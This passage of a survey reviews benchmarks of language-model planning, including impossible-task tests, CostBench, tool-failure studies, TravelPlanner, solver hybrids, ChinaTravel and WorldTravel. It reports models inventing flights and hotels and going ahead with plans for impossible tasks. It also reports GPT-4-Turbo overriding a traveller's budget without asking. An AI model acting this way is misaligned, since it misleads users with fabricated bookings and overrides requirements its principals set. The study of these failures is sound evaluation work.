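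More reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models less likely to decline, and Yeke and colleagues suspect that reasoning helps the models construct workarounds. HEAL's figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are consistent with this. With thinking on, the model handled distractors and synonyms better, and in those cases the task was possible. But it mentioned more absent objects when objects had been removed (51%, against 39% without thinking) and when scenes were contradictory (62% against 47%).

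Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Yeke and colleagues added a statement that declining was a valid response. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, the rate of declining rose from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18% to 91% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots. Much of the failure to decline therefore seems to come from treating every instruction as a demand for a plan. However, every instruction in this test called for declining, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, and the result doesn't show whether the new prompt would also make models refuse ordinary requests.

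Permission alone did not solve the equivalent problem with software. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made software tasks impossible by removing the tools they depended on:

1. Three strong models attempt each task with a fixed set of tools.
2. The researchers keep the tasks that all three complete and find the tools that every successful run used.
3. They remove those tools.

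This produced 1,036 tasks. A tool that three models share isn't always indispensable, so people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that about 94% were impossible.

The models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and they had an explicit way to stop. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.6% and the small Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planner and a separate executor reduced the average from 54.6% to 17.5%. The high rates for single models are harder to attribute to a habit of obeying, because the models were explicitly told to judge feasibility.

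### How CostBench finds the cheapest sequence

Tasks in *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) always remain possible, so the planner never has a good reason to stop. The benchmark is built around six travel tasks: choosing a destination, transport, accommodation, an attraction, a restaurant or somewhere to shop. After the user's preferences are recorded, the planner searches for candidates, filters them in one or more steps and selects one.

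In CostBench, a basic tool carries out one step and costs between 15 and 25 units, drawn at random. A combined tool carries out several consecutive steps. Its price is the sum of the basic tools' prices plus or minus a small random amount, so combining steps may or may not save money. CostBench excludes the tool that would do everything in one call, which leaves 15 ways to divide a five-step task into consecutive calls and 127 ways to divide an eight-step task.

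Suppose a shorter task has three steps, with searching at 20.00 units, filtering at 18.00 and selecting at 22.00. One combined tool searches and filters for 37.90, and another filters and selects for 40.05. The planner has three options:

- search, filter and select separately, for 60.00;
- search and filter together, then select, for 59.90;
- search, then filter and select together, for 60.05.

The standard is the option costing 59.90. For longer tasks, the benchmark finds it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a common method for finding the shortest route on a map. Here, each point on the map is a set of information the planner has obtained, and each tool is a road with a price. The algorithm always extends the cheapest partial route until it has found the cheapest way to the goal.

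After a disruption, the program recalculates the best route from the point the planner has reached. If the search-and-filter tool fails when the planner calls it, the new best route is to make three separate calls for 60.00. A planner gets credit for taking the best remaining route, even if it would have been a poor choice at the start.

The main score is the share of runs in which the planner's sequence of calls exactly matches the cheapest one. A separate score records whether the planner returned the right final answer by any route. Both exclude runs that never reached the goal. Without disruptions, the results included:

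| Model | Right answer, 5 steps | Cheapest sequence, 5 steps | Cheapest sequence, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 96% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 84% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 60% | not reported |
| GLM-4.5 | 91% | 54% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 34% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 14% | not reported |

Most models could do the task but often missed the cheapest sequence, though this added very little to the cost. Five basic steps cost about 100 units on average, and the totals for different sequences differ mainly by the small random amounts. A rule that always takes the tool with the lowest cost per step matched the cheapest sequence in 11% of runs, but it overspent by an average of 0.27 units. When Qian and colleagues increased the price differences, the models found the cheapest sequence more often. The exact-match score therefore partly measures careful addition,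 and a low score doesn't mean that a planner wastes much money.

### Lost tools, new prices and new wishes

CostBench has four kinds of disruption. The first two come with a message, and the others happen without notice:

- *Ban tool*: a tool that the planner calls fails and becomes unavailable.
- *Preference change*: the user sends new requirements during the task.
- *Cost change*: every tool gets a new price.
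- *Remove tools*: combined tools of a certain length disappear.

The basic tools remain available when combined tools disappear, and the researchers limit the number of bans so that there is always a route to the goal.

Cost changes lowered scores the most. In five-step tasks, GPT-5's exact-match score fell by about 20 percentage points from near-perfect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by almost 40. In the hardest cost-change setting, GPT-5 matched the cheapest sequence in only 34.9% of runs. Banning a tool lowered these two models' scores by roughly 5 to 10 points and the weaker models' scores by more. Removing combined tools had no consistent effect, perhaps because it also left fewer sequences to compare.

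The preference change is the only disruption that comes from the user, and it lowered the score of every model tested. Qian and colleagues rank it as less damaging than a banned tool, but this is weak evidence that planners handle changing preferences better than a changing environment, because the two disruptions require different amounts of re-planning. On a scale from 0 (the same calls) to 1 (entirely different calls), the researchers found that a banned tool changes the cheapest sequence of calls by 0.54 on average and a preference change by 0.30. A fair comparison would use tool bans and preference changes that alter the plan equally.

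The exact-match score also works better when tools become unavailable than when users change their preferences. It compares sequences of tool calls, but a user who has just decided against a beach holiday cares more about whether the final suggestion is still a beach.

### Noticing the fault and finding another route

Qian and colleagues argue that unannounced changes are especially hard because the planner must detect them first. Banning a tool alters the cheapest sequence more than a cost change does (0.54 against 0.38), yet the cost change lowers performance more. The prompt even told the models to check for changes in cost and availability at every step. But harder arithmetic could also explain the gap, because a cost change means redoing every sum, whereas a ban only removes one tool from the comparison.

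In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated noticing a fault from working around it. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and introduced faults that either produced an error message or returned a plausible-looking but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. Each fault either lasted for one call, so that trying again would work, or was permanent. The table gives the average share of faults from which nine models recovered when the prompt warned them that tools might fail and suggested what to do.

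| | One call only | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result, no message | 28% | 18% |

When a fault lasts for one call, the planner can recover by trying again, with or without an error message. The drop from 81% to 28% when the message is missing therefore happens mostly because planners don't notice the fault. An error message makes the fault obvious whether or not it is permanent, so the drop from 81% to 38% for permanent faults comes from what the planner does next. Usually it needs another route, but a quarter of the tasks have no alternative, and in those it should stop.

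The warning made a large difference to some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed. When one-call faults produced an error message, it completed 49% without the warning and 76% with it. When they produced no message, the warning raised its score from 6% to 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 7% to 43%. Both scores were still far below what the models achieved when nothing failed.

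Planners that use software tools often miss silent faults, and they often handle the permanent loss of a tool badly even when an error message reports it. HEAL's household tasks add a failure that better fault detection would not prevent. The planner sometimes notices that something is missing and has no other way to do the task, but produces a plan anyway.

Many benchmarks can't measure this last failure, because they give credit only for completed tasks. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a framework for training and testing recovery from tool failures, distinguishes cases where the planner should retry, switch tools or stop. But its main success scores exclude cases where the task can no longer be completed, because the benchmarks it builds on don't reward a correct decision to stop. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by separating 300 tasks with broken tools from 400 that call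 for a refusal.

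## TravelPlanner: itineraries checked by scripts

HEAL and CostBench deal mainly with limits of the environment. TravelPlanner, the 2024 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, also tests whether plans meet a traveller's budget and other requirements. GPT-4 passed 0.6% of the test tasks that year. Systems that pair a language model with a solver have since passed more than 90%, while GPT-5 without a solver passed 21%.

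### Requests, records and tools

Each of the 1,225 requests is for a trip within the United States in March 2022. A three-day trip visits one city, a five-day trip two and a seven-day trip three. The benchmark sets aside 45 requests for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for the final test, at three levels of difficulty:

- *easy*: one traveller with a budget;
- *medium*: two to eight travellers with a budget and one further requirement, about cuisine, room type or house rules such as whether pets are allowed;
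- *hard*: the same, but with three further requirements, which may include a ban on flying or driving.

Xie and colleagues built each request from a structured record of randomly drawn cities, dates and requirements, which GPT-4 turned into a traveller's message. After students had written a valid plan for each request, the researchers reset its budget based on that plan's cost, because the original budget might have been too generous.

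The database holds 3,827,361 flights and about 38,000 other records, covering cities, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. Much of it is invented. The researchers calculated each air fare by multiplying the distance by a random factor, and they randomly assigned real restaurants and Airbnb listings to cities. A planner that relies on what it learned in training about restaurants in Atlanta will therefore fail.

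In the *two-stage* mode, the planner starts with only the request. It has six search tools, one for each kind of record, and a notebook for saving what it finds. The run ends without a plan after 30 steps, or earlier if the planner fails or repeats itself three times in a row. In the *sole-planning* mode, the planner receives the destination cities from the student's plan along with all the records it needs, so it only has to combine them.

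### Environmental limits without a score of their own

TravelPlanner has two environmental constraints in addition to its eight commonsense rules and five user requirements. There may be no transport between two cities, or no attractions listed for a city. In either case the planner's search returns nothing, and the planner should then choose another route or destination.

TravelPlanner reports pass rates only for the commonsense rules and user requirements. Xie and colleagues argue that a separate environmental score is unnecessary, because a planner that runs into a closed route usually invents a flight or leaves a gap. An invented flight breaks the rule that every item must exist in the database, and a gap breaks the rule against missing information.

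But plans can break those two rules for other reasons. In one two-stage run, the planner was asked for a trip for two from Syracuse to Georgia in March 2022. It searched for flights in 2023, found none, and made up flight F1234567. Its plan would have failed in the same way if the route had been closed. In another case, the planner had all the information it needed but gave the return flight the outbound flight's number, which again broke the rule about existing items. The pass rate for that rule measures how often plans contain something unreal, not how well a planner copes when a route is closed.

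### One itinerary in the checker

Three people want to spend three days on a trip from Daytona Beach to Atlanta with a budget of $2,100. They need accommodation that accepts children under ten, they want the place to themselves, and they cannot fly. GPT-4-Turbo, working in sole-planning mode, put them in the "Bright, Modern, Clean, Spacious, Brooklyn Home" for both nights. That listing bans children under ten and has a minimum stay of three nights. If the rest of the plan is sound, the check goes like this:

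1. A separate call to GPT-4-Turbo turns the plan's prose into a form for each day, with fields for the city, transport, three meals, attractions and accommodation. It enters a dash for anything vague, such as eating on the road.
2. The script looks up every named item in the database and checks that no key information is missing. The plan passes both rules.
3. The script applies the other six commonsense rules. The plan passes five and fails the minimum stay, because it has only two nights.
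4. The script applies the user requirements. Four of the five apply, since the travellers didn't mention a cuisine. The plan passes on budget, room type and transport, and fails on the house rule about children.

The plan counts as delivered. It passes seven of the eight commonsense rules and three of the four user requirements, and these passes count toward the micro rates. It adds nothing to either macro rate and fails overall, because a single booking broke both a limit set by the host and a requirement of the travellers.

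The extraction step can introduce errors. If the extracting model garbles a restaurant's name, the script will wrongly count the restaurant as one the planner made up. Some later systems avoid this by having the planner fill in the form itself.

### GPT-4's 0.6%

In two-stage mode, GPT-4-Turbo produced a valid plan for six of the 1,000 test requests, and the other four models produced none. In sole-planning mode, GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate rose to 4.4%. The table shows some of its pass rates on the hard requests.

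| Constraint | Two-stage | Sole-planning |
|---|---|---|
| Every item exists in the database | 33.9% | 79.3% |
| No key information missing | 58.0% | 96.2% |
| Minimum stay | 51.1% | 30.1% |
| Budget | 4.4% | 25.1% |
| Ban on flying or driving | 18.6% | 77.5% |
| All constraints | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Many of the failures in two-stage mode came from incomplete searching. For a seven-day trip, a student's plan drew on an average of four flight searches and four distance searches, while GPT-4-Turbo saved the results of an average of 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 distance searches. It then made up the missing details or left them out. Invalid actions made up 37.3% of its tool-use errors, and it often repeated them after the tool had reported the problem.

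Planners struggled to stay within budget even when they had all the information they needed. One traveller had $3,000 for a trip from Detroit to San Diego, and GPT-4-Turbo's first complete plan cost $3,247. It replaced a few meals, which brought the total down to $3,216, although changing the flight or the accommodation would have saved more. It then treated the budget as a preference instead of a requirement, without checking with the traveller, on the grounds that a small excess might be acceptable.

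The figures for user requirements also partly reflect invented items. According to the project page of OSU NLP Group, which hosts the benchmark, the script does not assess user requirements in a plan that contains invented items or lacks key information. The published rates suggest that such plans count as failures. In sole-planning mode, for example, the pass rate for the ban on flying or driving (77.5%) is just below the share of plans in which every item exists (79.3%). A plan that respects a traveller's wish not to fly can therefore fail that requirement because it includes an invented restaurant.

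### Handing the search to a solver

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Plan Your Travels Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, had the language model describe the problem and left the choice of flights, hotels and restaurants to Z3, an SMT solver. Their system works in stages:

1. The language model reads the request and writes a list of steps in English for setting up the problem, grouped by type of constraint.
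2. It turns each step into Python code that looks up records and passes conditions to the solver.
3. The solver searches for a combination of bookings that satisfies every condition.
4. If no combination exists, the solver identifies a set of conditions that conflict, and the language model suggests a change to the traveller.

For a five-day trip to two cities, the traveller makes three journeys. The first must be on the first day, the last on the fifth, and the other somewhere in between. Counting days and journeys from zero, the conditions are roughly:

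```
journey_day[0] == 0
journey_day[1] > journey_day[0]
journey_day[1] < journey_day[2]
journey_day[2] == 4
```

Similar conditions cover the budget, room rules and minimum stay. The solver is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it will find a valid plan if one exists. It took 38 seconds per request on average, and 1.3% of requests exceeded the 30-minute limit.

The system's pass rate on the 1,000 test requests was 93.9% with Claude 3 Opus, 90.2% with GPT-4 and 67.8% with Mistral Large. Hao and colleagues also tried adding a first stage in which the language model converts the request into a structured record. With that stage, the pass rate with GPT-4 was 97.0%. ChinaTravel, which introduces a later benchmark, quotes this figure for the system.

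The system needs a good deal of preparation. Its developers wrote three worked examples from the training requests, each with the full list of steps and the matching code, refined the instructions on other training requests, and supplied the search functions. Most importantly, the examples include explicit code for the commonsense rules, such as avoiding repeated restaurants and respecting minimum stays. The unaided GPT-4-Turbo received little more than an instruction to keep the details in line with common sense, so the comparison with 0.6% overstates what the solver alone contributed.

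Hao and colleagues also tested requests with no solution, a case TravelPlanner leaves out. They wrote 39 such requests for international trips at Christmas and tried each with simulated users, some of whom refused to change one thing, such as the airline. The system found an acceptable compromise in 78.6% of cases on average, compared with 25.2% when the language model had to suggest changes without the solver. Users who refused to raise their budget were the hardest to satisfy, and the system found a compromise for them in 59.0% of cases.

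### Training a model on the rules

Other researchers have tried to improve the language model itself through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its higher-scoring attempts at tasks more likely. In TravelPlanner, the score can come from the benchmark's own rules. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 180 requests to train open models from the Qwen3 family. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 0.6% to 56.9% on the test, and a version a quarter of the size did almost as well.

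*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) trains the model and divides the work by day. A coordinator assigns a city and a suggested budget to each day. Separate copies of the same model then plan the days in parallel, and any copy can reject an assignment it finds impossible. A conventional program keeps a shared record of the money spent, the places booked and the means of transport, and it blocks any booking that would exceed the budget, repeat a place or mix incompatible transport. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the system passed 52.65% of the test requests, compared with 43.98% for a version that used the same model and tools but planned the days in sequence.

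The blocking program enforces four of the benchmark's 13 constraints, so part of the gain comes from exact checking. When Bui and colleagues removed the program, the validation score fell from 52.8% to 43.2%. They attribute much of the sequential planner's trouble to "constraint drift", in which a model loses track of the budget as search results pile up. On five-day trips, the sequential planner stayed within budget 98% of the time on day one but 42% on day five, while HiMAP-Travel went from 99% to 91%. But spending accumulates during a trip, so even a planner that kept track of the budget would be more likely to exceed it on the last day than on the first. The decline is therefore weaker evidence for constraint drift than the gap between the systems is for HiMAP-Travel.

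CARL, a training method that Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, describe, rewards a model for paying attention to constraints. It compares the model's output probabilities for the full request with those for the same request after the constraints have been deleted:

```
reward = plan is valid (1 or 0) + 0.001 × difference between the two
```

The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A large value means that the constraints affected the plan, but not necessarily in the right way. A model that booked flights because the traveller had ruled them out would also earn this part of the reward, so the first term has to favour plans that follow the constraints.

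The CARL experiments used sole-planning mode and the 180 validation requests, so the scores are not directly comparable with HiMAP-Travel's. Qwen3-8B passed 2.2% before training, 45.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.1% with the added reward.

These gains depend heavily on learning the unstated rules. The next table covers the 1,000 test requests, with planners that had to find their own information. For each family of constraints, it gives the share of plans that met all the constraints in that family. It also gives the share that met the constraints in every family.

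| Planner | Commonsense rules | User requirements | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2% | 6% | 0.6% |
| o3 | 14% | 48% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 71% | 21% |
| Planner-R1, 32B, early in training | 79% | 55% | 47% |
| HiMAP-Travel, 8B | 67% | 66% | 53% |

GPT-5 met all the user requirements more often than either trained system. It lost most of its marks on the commonsense rules, which are the same for every request but are not stated in it. A model can learn these rules from its scores during training, even with a few dozen requests. With CARL, the share of plans meeting all the commonsense rules rose from 8% to 82%, while the share meeting all the user requirements rose from 28% to 59%.

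Blocksworld is a useful comparison because its prompt states all the rules. In the CARL study, DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.2% of the Blocksworld problems without special training, and the smaller CARL-trained model solved 77.2%. On TravelPlanner, DeepSeek-R1 solved 12.2% and the CARL-trained model solved 56.1%. Familiarity with the checker explains a large part of this reversal, though training may also have improved the smaller model's handling of stated requirements.

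### More requirements, lower scores

Pass rates tend to fall as travellers add requirements, even for systems that do well overall. *TriFlow* (2025), a system that uses GPT-4o in separate stages for searching, planning and revision, passed 91.1% of the validation requests. It passed 96.7% of the easy requests, 95.0% of the medium ones and 80.0% of the hard ones. GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate in sole-planning mode also fell, from 8.0% on easy requests to 2.7% on medium ones and 2.2% on hard ones.

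Easy and medium requests differ in group size as well as in the number of constraints, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adding constraints. Medium and hard requests both involve groups, so TriFlow's fall of 15 points between them is better evidence of that effect. But the hard level also introduces bans on flying or driving, so the kind of constraint may matter too.

Bui and colleagues also tested HiMAP-Travel on FlexTravelBench, which adds requirements during the conversation. The system passed 44.3% of requests when the user added one requirement and 37.4% when the user added two, one after the other. Each addition can force the planner to revise the plan, so the drop reflects the difficulty of re-planning as well as the extra constraint.

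### The best unaided score

GPT-5's 21.2%, from the Planner-R1 study in September 2025, is the best well-documented score for a model without a solver, an outside checker or special training. GPT-5 ran at a high reasoning setting and could use the search tools and a calculator. Its recurring errors included repeating a restaurant, sending the traveler back to a city they had already left, leaving out the journey home, booking too few nights and inventing hotels.

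Wizwand's leaderboard *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)* lists higher scores. In April 2026 it had GPT-5-Chat at 38.68% when answering directly and at 59.25% inside *Mem2Evolve* (2026), a system of agents that build up tools and experience. The leaderboard does not show which requests these scores cover, whether the planner had to search for its own information, or whether "Pass@1" is the same as the final pass rate, so the 38.68% is hard to compare with GPT-5's 21.2%.

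Neither figure is a good estimate of how the strongest models of late 2026 would score. Researchers who still use TravelPlanner often run old models on it. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, from November 2026, used a version of GPT-4o released in May 2024 for its baselines. Newer models would probably score well above 21%, given how quickly GPT-5 overtook o3. A fairer test of planning would also state the eight commonsense rules in the prompt, since some of the rules are matters of taste.

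### Too simple, or a good division of labour?

The solver results may mean that TravelPlanner was never a hard planning problem. It has 13 types of constraint, all known in advance, and every request has a solution. The language is also easier than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote the requests from structured records and a system only has to convert them back. Real travellers do not start from such records, and they may leave out something important or contradict themselves.

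The other reading is that the solver results show how to divide the work, since language models are good at interpreting requests and solvers are good at searching through combinations without losing track of a condition. Hao and colleagues offer some evidence that this extends beyond travel. They gave GPT-4o a single travel example and a short description of each of four other problems, including warehouse routing and task allocation. GPT-4o found the best solution in 72% to 100% of cases on each problem with the solver, and in at most 4% without it.

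A third system complicates both interpretations because it reaches a similar score without a solver. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash write candidate plans. A program scored each plan and listed the constraints the plan broke, and the model used this feedback to combine and revise the better plans, producing up to 800 candidates per request. The pass rate on the validation requests rose from 5.6% for a single attempt to 95.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro then solved all the remaining requests by the same method.

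The model needed the feedback. When it wrote up to 800 independent plans and the program only picked out a valid one, the pass rate was 55.6%. If each attempt at each request had a 5.6% chance of success, 800 attempts would solve almost every request. So the model must have had very little chance of solving some requests until it learned which constraints its plans were breaking. This suggests that the search problem was not trivial, at least for models of that generation.

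It also suggests that a solver is only one way to supply what the language model lacked. Both methods depend on someone writing exact rules in advance, and those rules closely match the scoring rules. On balance, the high scores support the division of labour for problems whose constraints developers can list beforehand, but they are weak evidence that such a system would serve an ordinary traveller, whose needs may not be on the list.

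Hao and colleagues extended their system to new constraints, such as non-stop flights and preferred airlines, by adding a few lines of description rather than new worked examples. But a developer still had to know that travellers might ask for these constraints, and the database had to contain the relevant information. If a traveller mentions that their daughter gets carsick on mountain roads, the system has no condition to give the solver, and it could return a formally valid plan with a day of driving through the Rockies.

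## ChinaTravel and WorldTravel: feasibility scored apart from preferences

*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests planners on needs outside TravelPlanner's fixed list. It uses requests collected from people and introduces a small language in which evaluators can express new requirements without building a new checker. It also scores feasibility, requirements and preferences separately, so evaluators can check whether a planner produces more impossible plans when the traveller asks for more. Later benchmarks seem to disagree on whether this happens.

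### Collecting real requests

Between August and October 2024, 250 students answered a questionnaire for one yuan each, and the researchers kept 154 of their travel requests. A survey company gathered another 1,000 by April 2025. For comparison, the researchers had a language model write simpler requests, including 300 with only one requirement beyond the basic trip details. The 1,000 human requests contain 100 kinds of constraint, compared with 15 in the model's requests.

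The questionnaire showed respondents an example and listed the kinds of constraint the planner could handle, such as named attractions, hotel types and spending limits. The researchers discarded requests they could not check against their database. A need such as planning around a child's carsickness might therefore be missing from the final set of requests, either because the parent never mentioned it or because the request was discarded.

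Even so, people often expressed their needs indirectly. "Local cuisine", for example, means different food in Shanghai and Beijing. If a traveller's children cannot eat spicy food, Shao and colleagues expect the planner to rule out Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants, although some of these presumably serve mild dishes. They found that 78.4% of the formal statements for the 1,000 requests needed an inference of this kind, compared with 5.4% in TravelPlanner. When they blanked out the inferred names and asked models to fill them in, DeepSeek-V3 was right 76% of the time and GPT-4o 53%.

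### One request as a formula

ChinaTravel expresses constraints in a Python-like language. Its 35 basic functions look up facts such as the cost of an activity or a restaurant's cuisine, and evaluators combine them using arithmetic, comparisons, logical operators and loops. TravelPlanner can check a total budget but has no rule for a limit on meals alone, which an evaluator can check in ChinaTravel by writing a loop that adds up meal costs. GPT-4o drafted the formulas for the human requests, five annotators corrected them, and three of the benchmark's developers checked them all twice.

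In one request, two people from Nanjing want to spend three days in Hangzhou, see West Lake and keep to a budget of 2,000 yuan. Condensed and with simpler variable names, the formula is:

```
spent, seen = 0, set()
for act in allactivities(plan):
    local_trips = activity_transports(act)
    spent += activity_cost(act) + innercity_transport_cost(local_trips)
    if activity_type(act) == "attraction":
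        seen.add(activity_position(act))

sees_west_lake = {"West Lake Scenic Area"} <= seen
within_budget  = spent <= 2000
```

Between two sets, the symbol `<=` tests whether the second contains everything in the first.

Suppose a plan includes West Lake and lists trains for 480 yuan, two hotel nights for 700, meals for 560, tickets for 200 and local transport for 120. The loop adds these up to 2,060 yuan, so the plan meets the first requirement and fails the second. If the planner wrongly lists the hotel at 300 yuan a night instead of 350, the total falls to 1,960 and the plan passes both requirements, because the formula uses the costs listed in the plan.

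ChinaTravel uses 25 environmental checks to catch errors like this. They compare the plan's prices, timetables and opening hours with the database, and test whether travellers can get from each place to the next. Like TravelPlanner's commonsense rules, they include some assumptions about travellers' tastes. For example, dinner must fall between 17:00 and 20:00.

### Scoring the two kinds of constraint

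Shao and colleagues report one pass rate for the environmental checks and another for user requirements. Because a planner can appear to meet a budget by misstating prices, they add a conditional rate:

```
requirements met by plans that pass every environmental check
-------------------------------------------------------------
                 requirements in all plans
```

Together, the two Hangzhou plans meet three of four requirements, or 75%. If the first plan passes every environmental check, only the one requirement it meets counts towards the conditional rate, which is then 25%. The final pass rate is zero because neither plan passes everything.

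On the 300 easy requests, 70.6% of the plans GPT-4o produced unaided met every user requirement, but none passed every environmental check. DeepSeek-V3, also unaided, did slightly better, with a final pass rate of about 5% on the easy requests and 2.6% on the 154 from students.

The researchers' own system combines a model with symbolic search. The model translates the request into formulas and has up to five rounds to fix errors found by a syntax checker. A search program then builds the itinerary one activity at a time, trying candidates in the order the model recommends and backtracking when a plan fails the checks. The search is limited to five minutes per request, not counting the model's running time. The table gives results for the students' requests.

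| Planner | Every environmental check | Every user requirement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 46.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with search | 52.5% | 37.6% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with search and human-checked formulas | 57.7% | 46.1% | 45.4% |

The system with DeepSeek-V3 passed 23.3% of the 1,000 later requests. Shao and colleagues conclude that translation is the main bottleneck, but their results on the students' requests only partly support this. Correct formulas add 8.4 percentage points and still leave more than half of those requests unsolved. With those formulas, the system returned a plan for only 58.4% of requests, so the search is also a serious limitation.

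The results also suggest that solvers which do well on TravelPlanner may not work elsewhere. To the Globe, a solver-based system from 2024, passed 91.7% of TravelPlanner's validation requests but only 1.3% of the students' requests in ChinaTravel, even with human-checked formulas. ChinaTravel's plans schedule every visit, meal and journey within a city. Even after the researchers cut the choice to 22 places and divided the day into one-hour steps, a two-day trip gave the solver about 600,000 constraints.

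All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores say little about what the strongest models could now do alone.

### Preferences among valid plans

A preference in ChinaTravel is a formula that returns a number instead of true or false. For a traveller who wants to see as much as possible, the formula counts the attractions in the plan, and a higher count is better. The other preferences tested concern travel time between places, travel time to restaurants, the share of spending on food, the cost of hotels and distance from a chosen place.

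Shao and colleagues compare how well plans meet a preference only among plans that satisfy every other requirement. They took 50 easy requests that their system had already solved, added a preference, and had the model consider it when recommending places. This improved the result for five of the six preferences, all except travel time to restaurants.

Pairs of preferences were harder to satisfy. When travellers wanted both cheap hotels and short journeys within the city, the average hotel bill fell from 1,440 to 585 yuan, but travel time rose by 48%, probably because cheap hotels tend to be further out. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a traveller would accept that trade-off.

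This experiment cannot show whether preferences make plans less feasible. It starts from requests the system can solve, and in the tests with two preferences, a comparison counts as a tie if the plan made with the preferences and the plan made without them both break a constraint.

### Timetables with almost no slack

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, measure feasibility on a harder kind of problem. Their 150 tasks are set in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, and each has between 10 and 23 constraints. The constraints are tightly coupled, which means that one booking limits the times available for the others. For any two consecutive activities, the plan must satisfy:

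```
next start >= previous finish + travel time + arrival buffer
```

In one task, a family of four has a day in Berlin. They must enter the DDR Museum at 10:00 and stay for at least two hours, then spend at least an hour at lunch. Their slot at the Berlin Story Bunker is at 14:00, and the visit takes at least four hours. Their cathedral visit is at 18:30, and they must arrive 15 minutes early. They can't leave the bunker before 18:00, so they have at most 15 minutes to reach the cathedral. Entering the bunker an hour later would make the cathedral visit impossible.

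The designers create this tightness deliberately by writing a valid itinerary and then marking other time slots as sold out or changing the number of tickets left, often until only that itinerary works. The checker can then test for particular times, such as entry to the museum at 10:00, but it could wrongly reject a second valid itinerary if one remained. To reduce that risk, a second annotator solved each task independently and an outside reviewer checked the answer. Five people who tried a sample of 30 tasks produced feasible plans 77.9% of the time.

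Planners attempt the tasks in two settings. Each search returns a written description in the text setting and a screenshot of a booking page in the image setting, where a greyed-out button may be the only sign that a slot is unavailable. GPT-5.2, the best of the ten models tested, produced feasible plans for 32.67% of tasks with text and 19.33% with images. Claude Opus 4.5 produced them for 21.33% with text and 14.00% with images.

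Feasibility also dropped as the number of hard constraints rose. With text, the models averaged 36.3% on tasks with six or seven hard constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven. If each constraint carried the same independent risk of failure, the 36.3% rate would fall only to about 19% at ten or eleven. Tight coupling could explain the steeper decline, but the tasks may also differ in other ways.

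### Telling the model to ignore soft constraints

WorldTravel's hard constraints concern time: entry slots, opening hours, length of visit, and travel time with an arrival buffer. Its soft constraints are the exact price of each booking and the choice of the right hotel. These labels don't match the usual distinction between requirements and preferences. A ticket price is a fact, so getting it right isn't a preference. A wish for an in-depth museum visit is a preference, but it counts as a hard constraint because it sets how long the visit must last.

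To find out whether soft constraints get in the way of feasible scheduling, Wang and colleagues told four models to ignore prices and hotels and concentrate on the timetable. GPT-5.2 went from 32.67% to 33.33% with text and from 19.33% to 21.33% with images. Converted into numbers of feasible plans out of 150, the results were:

| Model | Text, all constraints | Text, soft ignored | Images, all constraints | Images, soft ignored |
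|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 50 | 29 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25 | 30 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 26 | 12 | 9 |
| Doubao-1.8-Pro | 13 | 27 | 6 | 15 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that soft constraints have limited impact on feasibility. For GPT-5.2, the evidence is one extra task with text and three with images, differences that could easily arise by chance when a model repeats a test. Treating the two text runs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points worse to 11 points better, so the result is compatible with no effect or with one large enough to matter.

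The evidence for an effect is stronger in the other models. Doubao's score with text doubled, and scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons. Across all eight, feasible plans increased from 160 to 202 out of 1,200, which is probably not due to chance.

The cause is less clear, because the new prompt told the models what to ignore and also opened with a list of the timing rules they had to obey. Some of the improvement may come from that reminder. The experiment also mostly removes extra work, since calculating the price of lunch doesn't affect when lunch can start, so it provides little evidence about preferences that rule out places or times.

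### What TravelEval adds to a request

In *TravelEval*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result, a "non-linear performance collapse" as preferences accumulate. They extended ChinaTravel's database and generated 1,150 requests. Easy requests contain only the essentials, medium ones add one or two preferences, and hard ones add three or four, including things to avoid. Of these requests, 150 are arranged in groups that share the same core trip details but differ in preferences and constraints.

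TravelEval has 22 measures but no overall feasibility score. One measure tracks whether the plan has the kind of lodging, transport and food the traveller wanted. Every model scores lower on it as requests get harder, which shows that planners miss more preferences when there are more to meet. A plan can miss a preference and still be feasible, for example by offering noodles to someone who wanted hotpot.

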